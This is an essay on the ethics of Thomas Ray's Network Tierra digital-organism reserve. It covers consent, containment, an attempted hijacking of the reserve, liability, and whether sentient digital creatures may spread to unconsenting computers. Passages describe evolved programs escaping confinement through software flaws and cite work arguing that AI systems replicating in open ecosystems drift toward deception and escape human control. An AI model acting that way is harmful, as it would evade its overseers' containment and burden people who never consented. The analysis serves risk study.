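The machines would belong to volunteers, who would run Tierra in the background like a screen saver. Tierra itself did not spread, so owners had to download and install it (*Network Tierra FAQ*), and they could shut it down at any time. Ray still asked them to keep it running most of the time for years. He expected people to give up within days, weeks or months if they got nothing out of it, so he planned a tool that would let them watch the organisms on any machine. *Revolution in A-Life Evolution* (Slack, 1994) reported that Ray hoped "a reverence for life" would be reason enough for most volunteers.

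Asking owners first was right, but an owner can agree only for her own machine. Other people may work on it, and everybody shares the network. Ray also thought the reserve's designers should ideally install new versions themselves, probably through accounts on volunteers' computers. That would have saved the volunteers trouble, but someone who had agreed to host one version could have ended up hosting another she knew nothing about.

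Ray proposed letting wild organisms evolve and then looking for useful ones, rather than deciding in advance what would evolve. He argued that someone who knew only algae could never have planned to breed corn. "Digital naturalists" would study the wild organisms, capture a few, breed or edit them, and then neuter them so that they couldn't multiply on a customer's machine. Companies could sell these tame organisms, but the wild ones would be in the public domain. Ray thought the most likely products were programs that find their way around networks on their own. He ruled out accounting software because evolution is poorly suited to exact calculation.

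*A Proposal to Create Two Biodiversity Reserves* paired this project with a reserve in the Sarapiquí region of northern Costa Rica, where some of the last large areas of rainforest faced imminent destruction. In *A Proposal to Consolidate and Stabilize the Rain Forest Reserves*, Ray (1995) wanted to protect the forest and develop nature tourism around it, so that people living nearby would have an economic reason to keep it. He also planned to put the profits from selling the network version of Tierra toward the forest.

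If Ray had had money for only one of the two reserves, he should have chosen the forest. A forest has monkeys that can suffer and species that nobody can bring back, whereas Tierra's organisms showed no sign of feeling anything, and Ray could restore many of them from disk. The digital reserve imposed less on other people, because hosting it was voluntary, while the Costa Rican government had said it was willing to expropriate the land for the forest reserve if necessary. Saving a forest may justify forcing a landowner to sell, but preserving programs that feel nothing would not justify taking over anyone's computer.

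### Ray's safeguards

Tierra's organisms can run only on its virtual computer. Ray argued that their code is just data on a real machine, and no more likely to work there than a Macintosh program on an IBM PC. The network version also kept organisms from contacting real computers directly. If an organism tried to move to an address, the Tierra software substituted the closest matching address of a participating machine. Organisms couldn't reach a host computer's disk, or any memory beyond the block its owner had lent. Ray compared Tierra to a mail program, which safely carries messages from people who are "beyond control, and sometimes actually malicious", because the messages are only data.

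That comparison is less reassuring now that people know email attachments can be harmful. Data can do harm if the program that handles them has a flaw or treats them as instructions. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, had already pointed out that a text file can spread a virus if an editor executes commands hidden in it. The Tierra software confined the organisms, so the safety of everyone outside depended on whether it had flaws that would let them escape. A mutation could exploit such a flaw by chance, and if the organism left more copies as a result, selection would spread the mutation, as it spread the tic-tac-toe program that won by crashing its opponents.

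Ray also planned strict limits on how much each organism could send, to stop mutants from "spewing to the net". If traffic was still too heavy, he would charge organisms for access so that they evolved to use less. This would have helped people who shared the network and had never heard of Tierra. The charge is clever because it makes selection favour organisms that burden outsiders less, but it works only for the burdens that the maker remembers to charge for.

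Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to give an outside opinion. Ray borrowed computers from several institutions so that Shimomura could experiment on a live network during a 1995 workshop, but Shimomura decided not to do so there, according to Ray (1995) in *A network experiment*. He did warn that someone might take over the reserve and use volunteers' processors for other purposes, such as breaking codes. Manor Askenazi later tried a takeover of this kind, using fast-copying organisms that were supposed to displace the wild ones and then kill themselves, leaving room for organisms that carried his own code. It hadn't worked by the time Ray (1996) described it in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra*, because the suicidal behaviour evolved away too soon.

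Organisms could also affect their hosts without escaping. Tierra went to sleep for ten minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse, and other machines in the network could detect this. *Results*, a 1997 account of the first tests, graphs the speed of six machines over 24 hours and notes that a user evidently touched one of them only once. Such graphs are a rough record of when people were at their desks, and volunteers needed to know this before they agreed to take part.

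Harvesting would have weakened the main safeguard. Ray suggested translating the tamed organisms into code that runs directly on customers' machines, for speed. Outsiders would then have depended on every company neutering its organisms properly, which Ray couldn't have ensured because anyone could take organisms from the reserve.

Donated processor time also costs more than it used to. Spafford noted that most computers in the early 1990s used the same amount of energy whether or not they were running a program. Modern processors use much less when they are idle, so a reserve like Ray's would now add to its volunteers' electricity bills and, depending on how the power is generated, to pollution that affects other people and animals.

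### What became of the network

The first three tests, between November 1996 and January 1997, lasted a few days each and used about 140 machines at seven universities and research institutes in Japan, the United States and Europe. Ray started them with an organism that had two types of cell, by which he meant parallel strands of one program. Some cells copied the organism's code, and others, the sensory cells, gathered information about conditions on other machines. He hoped more types would evolve. Instead, the organisms lost their sensory cells and moved at random, even though more than a third of the speed readings in one test came from sleeping machines, where any arriving organism would die.

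Ray (1998), in *Functional Sensory System*, reported that organisms kept their senses indefinitely once he had fixed the faults in the sensory system that had caused the losses. No new cell types appeared at first, according to *Discussion* (1998). *Evolution of Complexity* later described organisms whose sensory cells had split into two groups that did different work, making three cell types in all. Ray admitted that nobody knew whether digital evolution could come anywhere near what biological evolution had done. For the past two decades he has studied psychoactive drugs instead, according to the company Mindstate Design.

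Ray's accounts of the tests describe no escapes, but he did breed his organisms to spread. *Network Tierra* describes a routine he called the "apocalypse", which killed everything on a machine at random intervals so that only lineages that kept moving could survive. The routine was harmless inside a virtual network, but it selected for the trait outsiders would have most reason to fear if the organisms ever got out.

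### Programs that spread without permission

Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, asked whether computer viruses are alive and decided that they are not. The computer does the copying and uses the energy, and human programmers make the changes that turn one strain into another. His ethical objection to releasing viruses doesn't depend on that answer:

1. A virus runs on people's machines without their knowledge or consent.
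2. Once it is loose, nobody can recall or control it.
3. Even a virus that its author meant to be harmless does damage, because of bugs and unexpected interactions.
4. So it is wrong to release one, even as an experiment.

The first step would be enough in most cases. A stranger who enters your house uninvited to wash the dishes shouldn't be there, even if he washes them well. The other two steps explain why his good intentions do little to reassure the owner. Spafford compared research on computer viruses to research on smallpox or anthrax, and suggested doing it on specially built systems so different from ordinary computers that a virus couldn't work anywhere else. Tierra is such a system, and Ray asked permission, so his reserve avoided most of what Spafford condemned.

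Gordon (1999) also calls it irresponsible to experiment on a college's or employer's network without consent. She leaves open whether publishing a virus online amounts to releasing it. The question would be difficult for a maker of artificial life too, because anyone who downloaded the organisms could breed them with fewer precautions.

Spafford ends by saying that "real life" matters much more than "artificial life". That is true if artificial life means computer viruses, which feel nothing, but he doesn't argue that it would still be true of artificial creatures that could suffer.

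He also doubted that a virus could evolve, because he thought an evolving virus would have to be bigger than most of the programs it infected. Researchers now take evolving software more seriously. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and people lose control. It argues that selfish copying in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Boudry makes the same distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, between domesticated and feral software. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects people to control reproduction at least initially, because they will decide which systems get computing power.

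Ray's reserve would have combined the two scenarios, with an ecosystem inside and breeders collecting what it produced. Outsiders would have been safe only as long as people controlled which machines belonged to the reserve.

Ulrich, at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes several ways to govern evolving software, including "digital biosafety levels" and limits on how fast programs copy themselves. The limits are modelled on epidemiologists' R0, the average number of people each infected person infects. If 1,000 copies of a program are loose and each leaves an average of 0.8 successors before it dies, about 107 remain after ten rounds. With an average of 1.2 successors, there are about 6,190. But selection favours variants that leave more successors, so a program that is under the limit when it is tested for safety may later exceed it, and the maker would have to keep measuring.

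### Who pays for the damage

Suppose an organism escapes through a flaw in its maker's software and erases a dentist's appointment records. The law has at least three models for deciding whether the maker must pay, though the details vary between countries.

To win a negligence claim, the dentist must show that the maker owed him reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused his loss. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $10,000 security test would have prevented a 2% chance of $1 million in damage, the expected loss is $20,000 and the maker should have paid for the test. A careful maker therefore confines her organisms, monitors them and keeps up with other researchers' discoveries. Ray's safeguards would have helped him in court.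 But if a maker has been careful and something still goes wrong, the dentist bears the loss. He might also find it very hard to show what went wrong, because the code evolved and nobody wrote it.

The rule for dangerous animals, which Weinberg's theory of parenthood borrows, is stricter, because a tiger's keeper generally has to pay for the harm it does even if she was not careless. The traditional common-law rule for animals that are usually tame, such as dogs, is milder and makes the owner liable without fault only if she knew that her animal was dangerous. A court would have to decide which kind of animal a digital organism resembled. One bred to move from machine to machine looks more like a dangerous animal, while one that can run only in Tierra looks more like a tame one. Under this model, the maker would be expected to carry insurance or to keep fewer and safer organisms. She would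 also have a reason to take precautions that no court would have thought of requiring. But the model might deter small laboratories from useful research.

Product liability applies to businesses that supply products with defects in the design, in a particular item or in the warnings. It fits Ray's harvest well, because a company that sold an organism as a network tool would have to make sure the neutering worked and tell customers how to remove the organism. A revised European Union directive, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business, so it might not cover a researcher who gave wild organisms away. An evolved organism has no intended design for a court to compare it with, so the court would have to ask how safe the public was entitled to expect it to be.

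The animal rule is the fairest of the three for a population that is still evolving and could escape, because the maker chose to keep it, she can't predict what it will do next, and the dentist gets nothing from it. But all three models protect only outsiders. They also give the maker a financial reason to erase her creatures at the first sign of trouble. That would be harmless with Tierra's parasites but terrible with creatures that can speak.

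### Confining, altering and destroying

If creatures with moral status endanger outsiders, their maker may usually confine them to their own world, provided they can live decently there. A hospital may likewise isolate a patient with infectious tuberculosis although she has done nothing wrong. It must still feed and treat her, and release her when she is no longer infectious.

Altering the creatures is harder to justify than containing them, so a maker should first try to repair the containment. People neuter cats, partly to protect songbirds, and a maker could similarly remove digital crabs' ability to copy themselves onto unfamiliar machines. Doing this to a creature that can speak, without its consent, would be a serious wrong in most circumstances, and changing what it wants would usually be worse.

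A maker may destroy her creatures only if they are about to do serious harm and nothing gentler would stop them in time. Police may shoot a tiger in a school playground, but not one asleep in its cage. Victor Frankenstein refused to make his creature a companion because he feared what their descendants might do, but speculation about distant descendants doesn't justify killing creatures that are already alive. If creatures that can use language deliberately attacked a hospital's computers, the maker could talk to them, and she could use as much force as would be justified against human attackers.

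### A population that can survive only by spreading

Conflict is hardest to resolve when the creatures need what belongs to others but aren't attacking anyone. Imagine a reserve like Ray's, inhabited by 10,000 digital crabs that can feel. Suppose they have evolved so that each crab's cells are scattered over many machines, as Ray thought might happen, and nobody can pause or save a whole crab. The volunteers who host the crabs are leaving, and soon the crabs will survive only if they spread to machines whose owners haven't agreed to host them. The maker controls the list of permitted addresses and could open it. If she does, about a million home computers will run a little slower, and there is a small chance that a hospital system will fail.

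Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would add up all the gains and losses. Suppose, for illustration, that a crab's life counts for a thousandth of a person's. The population then counts for ten people, and saving ten people is worth slowing down many laptops. If a hospital failure would kill 100 patients, a 5% chance of it means an expected loss of five people, so the maker should open the list, but at a 20% chance the expected loss is 20 people and she should keep it closed.

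This approach is right that a life matters more than a slow laptop, but it runs into trouble when the crabs breed. After ten doublings there are 10.24 million of them, which count for 10,240 people and so outweigh a small town. They gained this weight by taking over strangers' computers. The maker could limit their breeding, but if the new crabs have good lives, a larger population may raise the total. The approach is incomplete, because it lets creatures strengthen their claim to other people's property by occupying more of it.

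A second view is that humans take priority. In its strong form, any human interest outweighs any interest of a crab, so the maker should let all 10,000 crabs die to stop films from stuttering. Few people would accept that reasoning about dogs. In a milder form, the maker should save human lives before crabs' lives but shouldn't sacrifice crabs for trivial human interests. This is more plausible but leaves out other animals. If one of the computers controlled the ventilation in a barn with 50,000 hens, priority for humans would give the maker no reason to protect the hens from the crabs.

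Sharing a species with someone is also a weaker relationship than having made a creature and left it dependent. If relationships matter, the maker may have more reason to favour her crabs than to protect a stranger's laptop. The owners could better argue that the machines are theirs and that they had no part in her project. That argument would apply equally if they were Martians, or speaking creatures in somebody else's digital world.

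On the third view, the maker must bear the costs because she caused the conflict, and neither the crabs nor the owners did. She should buy or rent machines, or pay people to host the crabs after telling them what is involved. The Costa Rican plan is a good model, since it tried to make neighbours benefit from the forest instead of expecting them to put up with it. At $5 a month each, 20,000 hosts would cost $1.2 million a year. That is more than a graduate student could pay, though a foundation could, so makers should set money aside or take out insurance before a run begins.

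This is the best starting point of the three, but it doesn't say what to do when her money runs out. Being willing to pay for damage also doesn't entitle her to risk patients' lives. A 1910 Minnesota court case suggests how far she might go in an emergency. A crew had kept their ship tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm. The court thought they had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. By analogy, the maker might let the crabs onto some strangers' machines for a few days while she looked for willing hosts, provided she told the owners, let them refuse and paid for any harm. But the ship needed the dock only until the storm passed, while the crabs would need a permanent home. She also probably couldn't tell a spare laptop from a machine that a clinic relied on.

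She should therefore keep the list closed. She should spend what she can on willing hosts, appeal for more, and stop the crabs from breeding so that fewer need room. If that fails, she may have to let the remaining crabs die, as painlessly as she can. Anyone who finds a stray crab on their own computer may remove it, but should send it back alive if that is easy.

The maker could have avoided most of this if she had been able to pause the crabs while she looked for room. If there is a real chance that sentient creatures will evolve, she should not start a run in which one animal's body can spread over machines that she can't stop at the same time.
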